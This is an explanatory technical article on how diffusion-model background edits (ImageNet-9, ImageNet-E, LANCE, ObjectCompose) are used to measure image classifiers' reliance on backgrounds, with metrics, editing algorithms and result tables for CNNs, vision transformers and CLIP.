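# Testing large vision models with backgrounds edited by diffusion models

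## What a background test measures, and which models are tested

Image classifiers sort photographs into classes such as "plunger" or "tennis racket". They learn from examples in which objects mostly appear in their usual places, so a classifier can learn the places along with the objects. A background test is meant to measure how far this has happened. Testers change an object's background, leave the object unchanged, and count how often the classifier still names the object correctly. Since 2023, several research groups have used diffusion models, a type of image generator, to make the changed pictures.

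*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows a synthetic picture of a plunger on a badminton court, which CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches pictures with text, labels "tennis racket". Showing that the court caused the error would require a second picture that CLIP labels correctly, with a neutral background and every pixel of the plunger unchanged. Any change other than the intended change of background is called an artifact. If the generator bends the handle or flattens the rubber cup, that artifact alone might explain the error. How the picture was chosen also matters, because a large enough set of images contains some odd mistakes whatever the backgrounds. Plungers and rackets are also both sticks with round heads, so a model may confuse them on a bathroom floor too.

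That evidence is missing for this plunger. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, drew the plunger and the court together, so no other picture shows the same plunger. Zhang and colleagues also kept only images that four chosen models, including CLIP ViT-L/14, had already misclassified. The picture therefore illustrates the hypothesis but gives very little evidence for it.

### Sensitivity, accuracy and the drop

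The object is what the label names, and the background is everything else in the frame. An object mask marks which pixels belong to the object, so that an editor can leave them unchanged. Background sensitivity is how much a model's answer about an object changes when only the background changes.

Most benchmarks report something coarser. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images on which the model's highest-scoring class is the labelled one. The accuracy drop is top-1 accuracy on the original images minus top-1 accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points. Where both figures come from the same photographs before and after editing, the drop is a difference between two flows:

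$$A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{edited}} = P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong}) - P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right})$$

Suppose that, after the backgrounds of 100 images are edited, a model gets 12 wrong that it had classified correctly and 5 right that it had misclassified. Its accuracy drops by 7 points, although its answer changed on at least 17 images. Changes from one wrong class to another do not affect accuracy. A model can therefore be quite sensitive to background edits and still show only a small drop. Artifacts from the editing can also cause a large drop in a model that barely uses the background.

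Another choice is whether to express the loss as points of accuracy lost or as the share of accuracy retained. A model that starts higher has more to lose, so the two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. The table gives two such reversals. One is between older convolutional networks scored by Zhang and colleagues. The other comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023). *ImageNet-E* tested CLIP zero-shot (without training on the classes) and again after further training on labelled images. The backgrounds in this comparison were adversarial, meaning that a diffusion editor had optimised them to make a classifier wrong.

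| Model | Test images | Starting accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 62.77 | 52.97 | 15.6% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 67.66 | 55.28 | 18.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | ImageNet-E, adversarial | 80.01 | 36.14 | 54.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | ImageNet-E, adversarial | 93.68 | 38.33 | 59.1% |

ResNet101 loses more percentage points of accuracy than VGG19 but keeps a larger share of its original accuracy, because its drop is about 4% larger and its starting accuracy about 8% higher. The drop in points is the number of additional pictures in a hundred that the model gets wrong, which is useful to someone deploying it. The share kept is closer to a measure of how fragile the model's existing ability is. Both numbers need more caution for ImageNet-D, because the starting accuracy comes from ordinary ImageNet photographs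 and the edited accuracy from unrelated synthetic pictures, so the subtraction compares different objects as well as different backgrounds.

### The models

Supervised classifiers learn from images with one class label each, here usually the 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The older kind is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over the picture in many layers. A ResNet, which is a type of CNN, then averages the resulting features over all positions before it scores the classes. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) describes how an extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches for the final decision. A ViT-B/16 at 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the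 object fills a tenth of the frame, about 20 patches show the object and the rest show background. Neither design specifies which positions the model should ignore, and training rewards any cue that predicts the label.

CLIP learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. An image encoder (a ResNet or a ViT) and a text encoder each produce a vector, called an embedding. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ false ones. For zero-shot classification the tester writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a plunger", and takes the class whose sentence lies closest to the picture:

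$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_i)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(t_i)\rVert}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of the picture and $g(t_i)$ is the embedding of the sentence for class $i$. CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100, and converts them into probabilities, which doesn't change which class ranks first. Even at the cap, a gap of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one class only about 2.7 times as probable as the other, but top-1 accuracy counts such a near miss as an error. The picture's embedding has to match a caption for the whole scene, so a badminton court plausibly moves it closer to sentences about rackets. The sentences also cause errors. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 points on ImageNet just by putting the class name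 into a sentence and averaging over 80 such sentences. Errors caused by wording affect original and edited images alike, so they largely cancel in a paired drop but remain in a raw score.

*EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP's training objective but initialises the image encoder with EVA, a network already trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Training then continues on up to two billion image-text pairs. The largest model has 5 billion parameters and reaches 82.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 428 million parameters. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) later scaled the method to 18 billion parameters, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder as successors trained on more than 40 billion pairs.

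Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without labels or text. One network learned to match another's output on different crops of the same picture, and on patches hidden from the first network. The resulting features have no class names attached, so classifying images requires training a linear classifier on top of the frozen features, usually with ImageNet labels. A background test of DINOv2 is therefore partly a test of that classifier and of whatever it learned from ImageNet. The best DINOv2 model scores 86.5% with a linear classifier. This is comparable to the 84.3% that CLIP ViT-L/14 scores with the same kind of classifier, not to CLIP's zero-shot 75.5%. DINOv3, the 2025 successor, has 7 billion parameters in its largest version.

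Vision-language assistants such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 attach an image encoder to a language model, which answers in free text. Because free text is hard to score, Zhang and colleagues gave the assistants two class names, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely, and counted how often they picked the right one. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA's 52.89% on ImageNet-D's background images is close to chance, even though it is far higher than the 20.64% of a CLIP model, ViT-B/16, whose choice was not narrowed to two names. All the assistants in that comparison had appeared by 2024, and their scores should not be taken as representative of current assistants.

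### How a diffusion model changes a picture

A diffusion model learns by damaging photographs. Li and colleagues describe the standard version: random noise goes into a picture $x_0$ in many small steps until, at the end, nothing of the picture remains. After step $t$ the picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A neural network sees the noisy picture and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes away part of what the network predicts. A new picture emerges that resembles the training photographs without copying a particular one. An editor can start halfway instead, by adding a moderate amount of noise to an existing photograph and removing it again; the less noise it adds, the more of the photograph survives.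 If the user requests no change, the output is a reconstruction control, and any accuracy lost on it is the cost of the editor itself.

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network uses to predict the noise, so that removing it at each step brings the picture closer to one that fits the prompt. CLIP can supply these numbers, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), so a generator may favour pictures that CLIP-type models rate as typical of the prompt. With a prompt alone, the model generates the whole picture, so two prompts for a plunger that differ only in the place they mention will usually give two different plungers.

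The editor needs a mask to keep the object unchanged. At each step, it overwrites the object's region with the original object, noised to the level of that step, and lets only the rest develop. This is a form of inpainting, which generates new content for a chosen region to fit the rest of the image. Because both regions go through the steps together, the new background can adapt to the object's edges. Li and colleagues also steer the edit with a score computed on the emerging picture, for instance how complex its texture is, and adjust every step slightly to raise that score.

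### ImageNet-9 and the trouble with cutting and pasting

Before diffusion editors, testers cut objects out of images and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate, fish) with 450 test images each. They chose broad classes because too few images had the bounding boxes that the method requires. As a result, mistaking one breed of dog for another is not an error in ImageNet-9, but it is in a benchmark that keeps ImageNet's fine classes.

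They cut the objects out with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates a foreground from its surroundings, and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. The Mixed-Same variant places each object on a background from another image of its own class, while Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet show why this comparison is useful. The model scores 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Of the 19.9 points lost between the original images and Mixed-Rand, 13.9 are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still suggests the right class. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge rough edges around the cut-outs and traces of the old background. Both variants share these faults, so the 6.0-point gap between them is much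 better evidence of reliance on the background's class than the full 19.9 points. The gap is a narrow measure, though, because some of the 13.9 points may reflect real sensitivity to light, scale or setting, which the subtraction removes along with the effects of the editing faults.

Across the ImageNet-trained models the gap ran from 6 to 14 points, and more accurate models tended to have smaller gaps. Models trained only on pictures with the object removed still classified 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the object rather than the background, because the hole left behind shows the object's size. A model trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of background-only pictures correctly. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst case, and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background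 that switched the model's answer to the background's class. That figure measures how easily an opponent could fool the model, and is a poor guide to the effect of an average change of scene.

Later researchers objected more to the visible seams than to the statistics. Li and colleagues argued that obvious artifacts make it unclear whether a classifier is reacting to the new background or to an unfamiliar kind of image. Zhang and colleagues pointed to deformed and misplaced objects. As evidence that diffusion editing does better, Li and colleagues report the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as represented by a neural network. Lower values mean greater similarity. Their random-background images score 15.57 against ImageNet, while ImageNet-9 scores 34.99. Because the distance is computed over whole collections, a set with a good score can still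 contain individual objects that the editor has spoiled.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds is still done, and it remains informative with the right comparison. Bersch and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on backgrounds from which an inpainting network had erased the original object. They then varied how closely the object's class was related to the background's original class. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the two classes became less related, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Every picture in that comparison is a composite, so the general effect of pasting does not explain the decline, and Bersch and colleagues warn against adding the gap between original-image and composite accuracy to it. They measured relatedness by how similar the two classes' representations are in trained classifiers, and the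 accuracy curves had different shapes when they instead used distances based on a dictionary hierarchy or on CLIP's text embeddings.

Xiao and colleagues considered using a learned model to fill the space behind a removed object, but decided against it because the model might have learned from its training photographs to repair a flower by adding an insect. Diffusion editors also learn from photographs, so anyone who uses one for a background test has to check that the original object is intact and that the new background contains no second object.

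## Repainting the background around a masked object: ImageNet-E

ImageNet-E uses the masked diffusion editing described above. A single number, λ, controls whether the new background is busier or plainer than the original. Li and colleagues varied busyness because they expected objects to be easier to recognise against simple backgrounds. Their results only partly support this, because plainer backgrounds also reduced accuracy.

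### The editing loop

The algorithm takes a photograph $x$ and a mask $M$, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. It first adds noise to the whole photograph with the noising formula given earlier, but only up to step $t_0 = 50$, so that some of the old background remains. How much remains depends on the length of the full noise schedule, which Li and colleagues do not give. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) puts the usual length at about 1,000 steps, in which case most of the photograph would still be visible at step 50. If the schedule were shortened to 100 steps, far less of it would be visible at that step.

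The algorithm then counts down from step 50 to step 1 and repeats the same operations each time. It first estimates what the finished picture would look like, by subtracting all the noise that the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts in the current picture $x_t$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

This is the noising formula solved for the clean picture. The estimate is necessary because a complexity score computed on $x_t$ itself would mostly measure the noise. The score, which the paper calls a loss, is the summed amplitude of the picture's Fourier transform:

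$$\mathcal{L}_c(\hat{x}_0) = \sum \left|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(\hat{x}_0))\right|$$

The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine stripes, and $\mathcal{A}$ takes the amplitude, or strength, of each wave. A picture of a hedge needs many more waves than one of a clear sky, which needs only a few strong ones. Summing the amplitudes is more useful here than summing their squares, because the squares always add up to a fixed multiple of the sum of squared pixel values, however the detail is arranged, while the plain sum grows when the same total energy spreads over more waves.

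Li and colleagues also tried counting only the high frequencies, which correspond to edges and fine detail, but this made the backgrounds noisy rather than richly textured. A more established measure of texture, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, counts how often particular shades of grey lie next to each other. These counts have no usable gradient, so they cannot guide an edit, but the researchers used them afterwards to check example images. The measured complexity rose and fell as intended.

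The algorithm next computes the gradient $\nabla_{bg}$ of the score, which gives, for every pixel of the estimate, the change in brightness that would raise complexity fastest. It adds this gradient to the ordinary denoising step:

$$x^b_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t) + \lambda\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{bg},\; \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Without the middle term, this is a diffusion model's usual denoising step, which draws the next, slightly less noisy picture at random around a predicted mean $\mu_\theta$, with variance $\Sigma_\theta$. The middle term shifts the mean. With λ = +20, each step goes up the gradient of the loss and the background becomes busier, while λ = −20 does the reverse and makes it plainer. The sign is easy to misread because a loss is normally minimised. With λ = 0, the mean isn't shifted, and the output is a reconstruction control.

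The last operation restores the object. The algorithm adds a suitable amount of fresh noise to the original photograph, giving $x^o$, and combines the two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^o + (1-M) \odot x^b_{t-1}$$

*Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images* (Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried, 2022) had already used this kind of blending, with CLIP steering the edit towards a text prompt. It repainted the region inside the mask and kept the rest, whereas ImageNet-E keeps the masked object and repaints the background. The blending suits diffusion models that work directly on pixels, as ImageNet-E's does. According to *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion*, it gives poor results in models that work on a compressed version of the image, because the compression loses detail.

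The method protects the object imperfectly. In the printed algorithm, $x^o$ has the noise level of step $t$ rather than step $t-1$, so a little noise remains on the object even after the final step. The paper's text describes the level of step $t-1$, which would leave none, but the difference is probably too small to affect a classifier. The mask is a bigger limitation because the editor treats everything outside it as background and repaints it, including an animal's shadow and any whisker or leg that the mask misses.

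### The photographs and the five background conditions

ImageNet-E starts from 4,352 photographs in 373 classes, about twelve per class. The masks come from ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks the object's pixels in part of ImageNet. Li and colleagues kept only animal classes, broadly defined to include corals and trilobites, and removed human-made objects such as stoves and mortarboards. They did this partly because animals more often appear in nature without messy surroundings, and partly because the diffusion model drew people badly. A mortarboard, for example, usually has a person under it, and the model would redraw that person as part of the background. In the failed examples, the masked object was intact but the picture as a whole looked strange.

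Each photograph goes through eleven edits, which gives 47,872 pictures. Six of the edits change the object's size, position or rotation. The other five change the background:

- reconstruction, with λ = 0
- a plainer background, with λ = −20
- a busier background, with λ = +20
- an adversarial background, where a classifier's error replaces complexity as the score to raise
- a random swap, which uses a background picked at random from ImageNet

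The plainer and busier edits both start from the photograph's own background, so a bird among branches stays among something like branches. They therefore test the effect of clutter more than that of an unusual place. Only the random swap moves the animal somewhere else. ImageNet-E has no control like the Mixed-Same variant of ImageNet-9, which put each object on a background from its own class, so the drop in accuracy from the random swap combines the loss of a helpful setting with all other effects of replacing the background.

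The selected photographs are also easy to classify. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 92.69% of them correctly before any editing, compared with about 77% of the full ImageNet validation set.

### What supervised classifiers lose

Li and colleagues tested fourteen supervised classifiers, a smaller and a larger version of each of seven designs. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of them. EfficientNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, though ConvNeXt's design is modeled on transformers. Swin is a vision transformer that compares patches within local windows.

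| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, plainer (−20) | Drop, busier (+20) | Drop, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.85 | 7.10 | 10.71 | 15.64 |
| DenseNet-169 | 92.37 | 5.81 | 8.43 | 11.61 |
| ViT-B | 95.38 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 10.98 |
| Swin-S | 96.21 | 5.18 | 7.33 | 9.31 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 6.04 |
| Mean of all 14 | 94.58 | 5.93 | 8.52 | 11.20 |

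The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 9.23 points for the busier backgrounds, which is the mean of only the seven smaller models. The seven larger ones lose 7.80 points on average, and all fourteen together lose 8.52. The text also gives drops of 10.20 points for Swin-S and 8.99 for the larger Swin-B as results at λ = +20, but those numbers are averages over all the edits, including changes of size and position. At λ = +20 the two models lose 7.33 and 6.23 points.

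The models classify most of the original photographs correctly, so the net drop in accuracy is close to the share of answers that the edit changed from right to wrong. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.31% of the originals, so at most that many answers could change from wrong to right. Its drop of 13.35 points therefore means that between 13.35% and 20.66% of all its answers changed from right to wrong. For ConvNeXt-B the range is 4.86% to 8.44%. The ranges don't overlap, and with 4,352 photographs the sampling error on ResNet-50's drop is below one point, so the difference between the two networks is real.

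The gap between older and newer networks looks smaller when we compare relative increases in error rate. On busier backgrounds, ResNet-50's error rate rises from 7.31% to 20.66%, a factor of 2.8. ConvNeXt-B's rises by a factor of 2.4, Swin-S's by 2.9, and the older DenseNet-169's by only 2.1. By this measure, Swin-S is no more robust than ResNet-50, although its drop in accuracy is only about half as large. The smaller drops of newer networks are therefore weak evidence that they have learned to ignore the background, since much of the improvement could come from higher accuracy overall.

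Shrinking the animal until it fills 8% of the frame lowers the accuracy of the seven smaller models by 8.7 points on average, about as much as a busier background does. At 5%, the average drop is 18.3 points.

Randomly swapping the background lowers accuracy more than making it busier for thirteen of the fourteen models. For the other, ResNet-50, the two drops differ by at most 0.01 points. Moving an animal to another place therefore usually reduces accuracy more than adding clutter to its original setting. The adversarial backgrounds, optimised against one classifier, lower accuracy by 16 to 35 points.

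Results by class suggest that added clutter does the most harm when the original background is simple. Li and colleagues report the largest losses for thin-limbed or tentacled animals on simple backgrounds. Black widow spiders lose 47 points, while squirrel monkeys, whose photographs are already full of foliage, lose much less. The paper does not state which edit these figures refer to, and each class has so few photographs that a handful of them can greatly change its result.

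To check whether the choice of animals had shaped the findings, the researchers also edited all 10,919 photographs in the ImageNet-S validation set, which covers 919 classes. After background edits, the seven smaller models lost 12.22 points on average and the seven larger ones lost 10.57. ResNet-50 again lost the most (16.48 points) and ConvNeXt-B the least (7.64), and every larger model lost less than its smaller version. The ranking of models therefore does not depend on testing only animals. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the paper does not specify which background condition was used and the larger set reintroduces the people and human-made objects that the editor handled badly. Classifiers may rely more on the background for a stove than for a fish, or the edited stoves may look worse. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) later provided a far larger collection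 for background tests, with 434,121 images including the unaltered ones.

### Why plainer backgrounds cost accuracy too

All fourteen models lost accuracy when the background was made plainer, with losses ranging from 3.75 points for ConvNeXt-B to 7.77 for EfficientNet-B3. ResNet-50 lost 7.30 points, more than half of what it lost on busier backgrounds. This suggests that added complexity is not the only cause of the losses, since a plainer background should then have left accuracy unchanged or raised it. Li and colleagues do not explain the result.

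Simply passing a photograph through the editor accounts for about 2 points of ResNet-50's drop. The remaining 5 points or so have several plausible causes. Smoothing the background can erase helpful cues that a classifier has learned to use, such as the ripples around a duck or the bark behind a lizard. The smoothness itself might also affect the classifier, since lowering every wave's amplitude lowers the background's contrast, and few training photographs show a sharp animal in front of a washed-out scene. Where the mask misses the tip of a tail or an antenna, the editor smooths that away too, so the model loses part of the animal. Only the loss of helpful cues would be what most people mean by reliance on the background.

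Background complexity still seems to matter. All fourteen models lost more accuracy at λ = +20 than at λ = −20, though the difference for EfficientNet-B3 was only 0.63 points. These differences can't be attributed to clutter alone, because the same strength of λ may not produce equally large changes in both directions. A background that is already plain can hardly be made plainer, but texture can always be added. Matching the edits by how much they changed the pixels would make the comparison fairer.

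### Networks trained to be robust

Several training methods make classifiers more resistant to other kinds of change, and Li and colleagues tested whether they also help when the background changes. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with tiny perturbations optimised to fool it, until the perturbations no longer fool it. Style training (SIN) uses ImageNet pictures repainted in unrelated artistic styles, so texture no longer reveals the class and the network has to use shape. A "debiased" network learns from pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. AugMix blends several distorted copies of each training picture.

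All the networks in the next table are ResNet-50s, so only the training differs. The last two columns come from an extra test in which the researchers put the animals on backgrounds strongly patterned with leopard spots or the eight trigrams of Chinese tradition.

| Training | Original accuracy (%) | Plainer | Busier | Random swap | Leopard spots | Trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.69 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 35.52 | 28.37 |
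| Adversarial | 81.96 | 4.75 | 13.62 | 15.25 | 56.91 | 44.75 |
| Style (SIN) | 91.57 | 7.61 | 12.19 | 13.58 | 28.83 | 42.83 |
| Debiased | 93.34 | 6.09 | 11.45 | 12.12 | 24.76 | 30.66 |
| AugMix | 93.50 | 6.26 | 8.38 | 12.94 | 36.15 | 37.30 |
| Many standard augmentations | 94.55 | 5.65 | 7.38 | 10.42 | 21.62 | 20.57 |

The paper concludes that adversarial training harms robustness to background changes. For this network, the busier backgrounds are weak evidence of that, because the adversarially trained version loses only 0.27 points more than the ordinary one. The evidence is stronger for random swaps and very strong for patterns, with accuracy falling to 25% on leopard spots. On plainer backgrounds, the adversarially trained version loses less than the ordinary one, even relative to its lower starting accuracy (5.8% against 7.9%). Because it copes well with smoothing and badly with added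 pattern, an average over the conditions would hide how much its sensitivity depends on the type of background change.

Under the ordinary edits, style training makes little difference. The style-trained network does about a point better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on busier backgrounds and slightly worse on the other two edits. It does clearly better on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of blur, noise and similar corruptions, so its robustness to those corruptions didn't carry over to new backgrounds. It loses less accuracy than the ordinary network on leopard spots but much more on the trigrams. Leopard is an ImageNet class, so the spots could mislead a classifier that relies on texture in a way that an abstract pattern would not. Style training is meant to reduce that reliance, which may explain the smaller loss on the spots. The larger loss on the trigrams is unexplained. Li and colleagues write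 that every robust network did worse than the ordinary one on that pattern, but the network in the last row of their results did better.

That last network is a ResNet-50 with no special defences, trained with many standard augmentations such as crops and colour changes. It loses 7.38 points on busier backgrounds, practically the same as the transformer Swin-S. The differences between designs in the first table therefore partly reflect differences in training. ConvNeXt-T, the smaller ConvNeXt, loses 6.26 points on busier backgrounds, about 7 fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50. Better training alone closes most of that gap, but only about half of the gap on random swaps.

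A more direct remedy is to change the backgrounds during training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 while randomly replacing the backgrounds of the 8,781 ImageNet training photographs that had masks. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set rose from 77.5% to 79.0%, and average accuracy on ImageNet-E rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The 1.5-point gain is considerable for so few masked photographs. However, accuracy rose by about the same amount on both sets, and it should have risen more on the edited pictures if the network had mainly learned to ignore backgrounds.

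## Replacing the background with a text prompt: LANCE and ObjectCompose

ImageNet-E's editor can make a background busier or plainer, but a tester cannot request a kitchen or a snowfield. Text-to-image models let the tester describe the new surroundings in words. LANCE and ObjectCompose both work this way and differ mainly in how they preserve the object. ObjectCompose masks the object before editing, while LANCE has no object mask and relies on information saved while the generator reconstructs the original photograph.

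### Editing a photograph through its caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tests which details of a photograph a classifier depends on, without listing them beforehand. A captioning model, BLIP-2, first describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (such as a painting instead of a photo). The researchers fine-tuned this model, LLaMA-7B, on about 600 sample edits from GPT-3.5. A filter discards edits whose meaning is too close to the class label, since these might turn the labelled object into something else.

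"Background" covers very different settings here. For a hockey puck on a wooden table, the language model's suggestions included a busy hockey arena and a thunderstorm. A thunderstorm is an unusual setting for a puck, but an arena should make the puck easier to recognise.

Stable Diffusion then has to redraw the photograph with only that one change. It first needs a noise pattern that leads back to the original, which LANCE finds by running the denoising process in reverse. The way Stable Diffusion follows captions makes this difficult. At every step it predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the caption better. The exaggeration pulls the reconstruction away from the original photograph. A technique called null-text inversion compensates by adjusting $\varnothing_k$, the numbers that represent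 the empty caption at step $k$:

$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\; \lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat z_k, \varnothing_k, c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the compressed picture saved while turning the photograph into noise, and $S_{k-1}$ is the picture that denoising produces at the same step, given the caption $c$. If the two stay close at every step, the final picture will be close to the original photograph.

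In the last stage, prompt-to-prompt editing, Stable Diffusion denoises again with the edited caption but reuses attention maps from the original. Some of these maps record which parts of the picture each word influenced, and others record how the parts relate to one another. Reusing them preserves the layout and is LANCE's main protection for the object. Prabhu and colleagues found that large changes, such as a new background, only work if the maps of how parts relate are reused for a small share of the denoising steps. The object is therefore least protected in the edits that matter for a background test. LANCE tries several shares and uses CLIP to check that the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption.

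### What LANCE's accuracy drops measure

The researchers tested 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were already known to rely heavily on context, with 50 photographs per class. The filters left 781 edited pictures. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. In the simpler "random word" baseline, a language model replaces a random word of the caption.

| Model | Original | Reconstruction | Random word | LANCE |
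|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 |

Reconstructing a photograph without editing it lowers scores by at most 0.4 points, so inverting and redrawing does almost no harm by itself. But this control changes the picture much less than a real edit does, because the caption stays the same. Reconstructions have a Fréchet inception distance of 13.6 from the originals, compared with 55.4 for edited pictures. Some of that difference is intended, since a painting should not look like a photograph, but the control does not test whether changing the caption also damages the object. Malik and colleagues, whose method is described next, found that it often does.

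The drops of 4.2 to 8.0 points combine all five types of edit, so they don't measure the effect of background edits alone. Prabhu and colleagues also report, for each type separately, how much the model's probability for the correct class changed in either direction, and background edits changed it most. However, in a study with 15 outside raters, background edits scored lowest for carrying out the requested change (3.3 out of 5), because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. These classifiers may be most sensitive to background, but some of the measured effect could come from edits to the wrong region.

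The raters judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the edited pictures, and for 93% of those with background edits. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, they could account for much of a drop of 4 to 8 points. That estimate is rough because the raters judged only 50 edited pictures. The accuracy comparison also isn't strictly paired. Some photographs produced more usable edits than others, so classes such as swimming caps have more weight in the edited set than in the original.

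### ObjectCompose: mask first, then prompt

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) again uses an object mask. FastSAM, a fast segmentation model, produces the mask from the photograph and the class name, and BLIP-2 writes a caption. A version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting then fills in everything outside the mask according to a prompt, which can be the caption or any other text.

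Unlike ImageNet-E's editor, which starts from a partly noised photograph, ObjectCompose starts from pure noise and takes 20 denoising steps. It therefore doesn't have to keep the layout of the old background. At each step it combines two noise predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, i, m) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, e_T, i, m) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, i, m)\big]$$

In this formula, $z_t$ is the compressed picture at step $t$, $i$ and $m$ are compressed versions of the photograph and its mask, and $e_T$ is the prompt after a CLIP text encoder has turned it into numbers. The first term is the prediction without the prompt, and the bracket is the difference the prompt makes. The guidance scale $w$ multiplies this difference, so the prompt has no effect when $w$ is 0, and the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt when $w$ is 1. Malik and colleagues set $w$ to 7.5,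 which produces backgrounds that follow the prompt closely.

They used four kinds of natural prompt:

- class label: "This is a picture of a" followed by the class name
- caption: BLIP-2's description of the original photograph
- colour: a vivid red, green, blue or colourful background
- texture: a background with textures, which may be intricate, colourful or distorted

The first two kinds name or describe what is already in the photograph, so they produce new but mostly fitting surroundings. The last two do not mention the object. A fifth kind of edit optimises the background to make a classifier fail.

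When given only a class name, the generator sometimes extended small objects into the surrounding area, and textured backgrounds could camouflage them. The researchers therefore preferred photographs with large objects and expanded the masks slightly, which should leave a thin rim of the original background around each object.

### Results for supervised classifiers

The dataset of edited photographs, ImageNet-B, is based on 5,505 originals from 582 classes. Unlike ImageNet-E, it is not limited to animals. Malik and colleagues compared their method with others on ImageNet-B<sub>1000</sub>, a subset of 1,000 photographs, two from each of 500 classes. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent on that subset. In the ViT and Swin model names, T stands for the "tiny" version and S for the "small" one.

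| Model | Original | Class label | Caption | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 95.5 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
| ViT-S | 97.5 | 94.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 |
| Swin-T | 97.9 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 84.1 |
| Swin-S | 98.3 | 95.4 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
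| Average | 97.71 | 94.70 | 91.08 | 83.37 | 81.55 |

ViT-T has a large effect on the averages. It loses 30.8 points on textured backgrounds, and without it the average drop on those backgrounds would be 13.7 points instead of 16.2.

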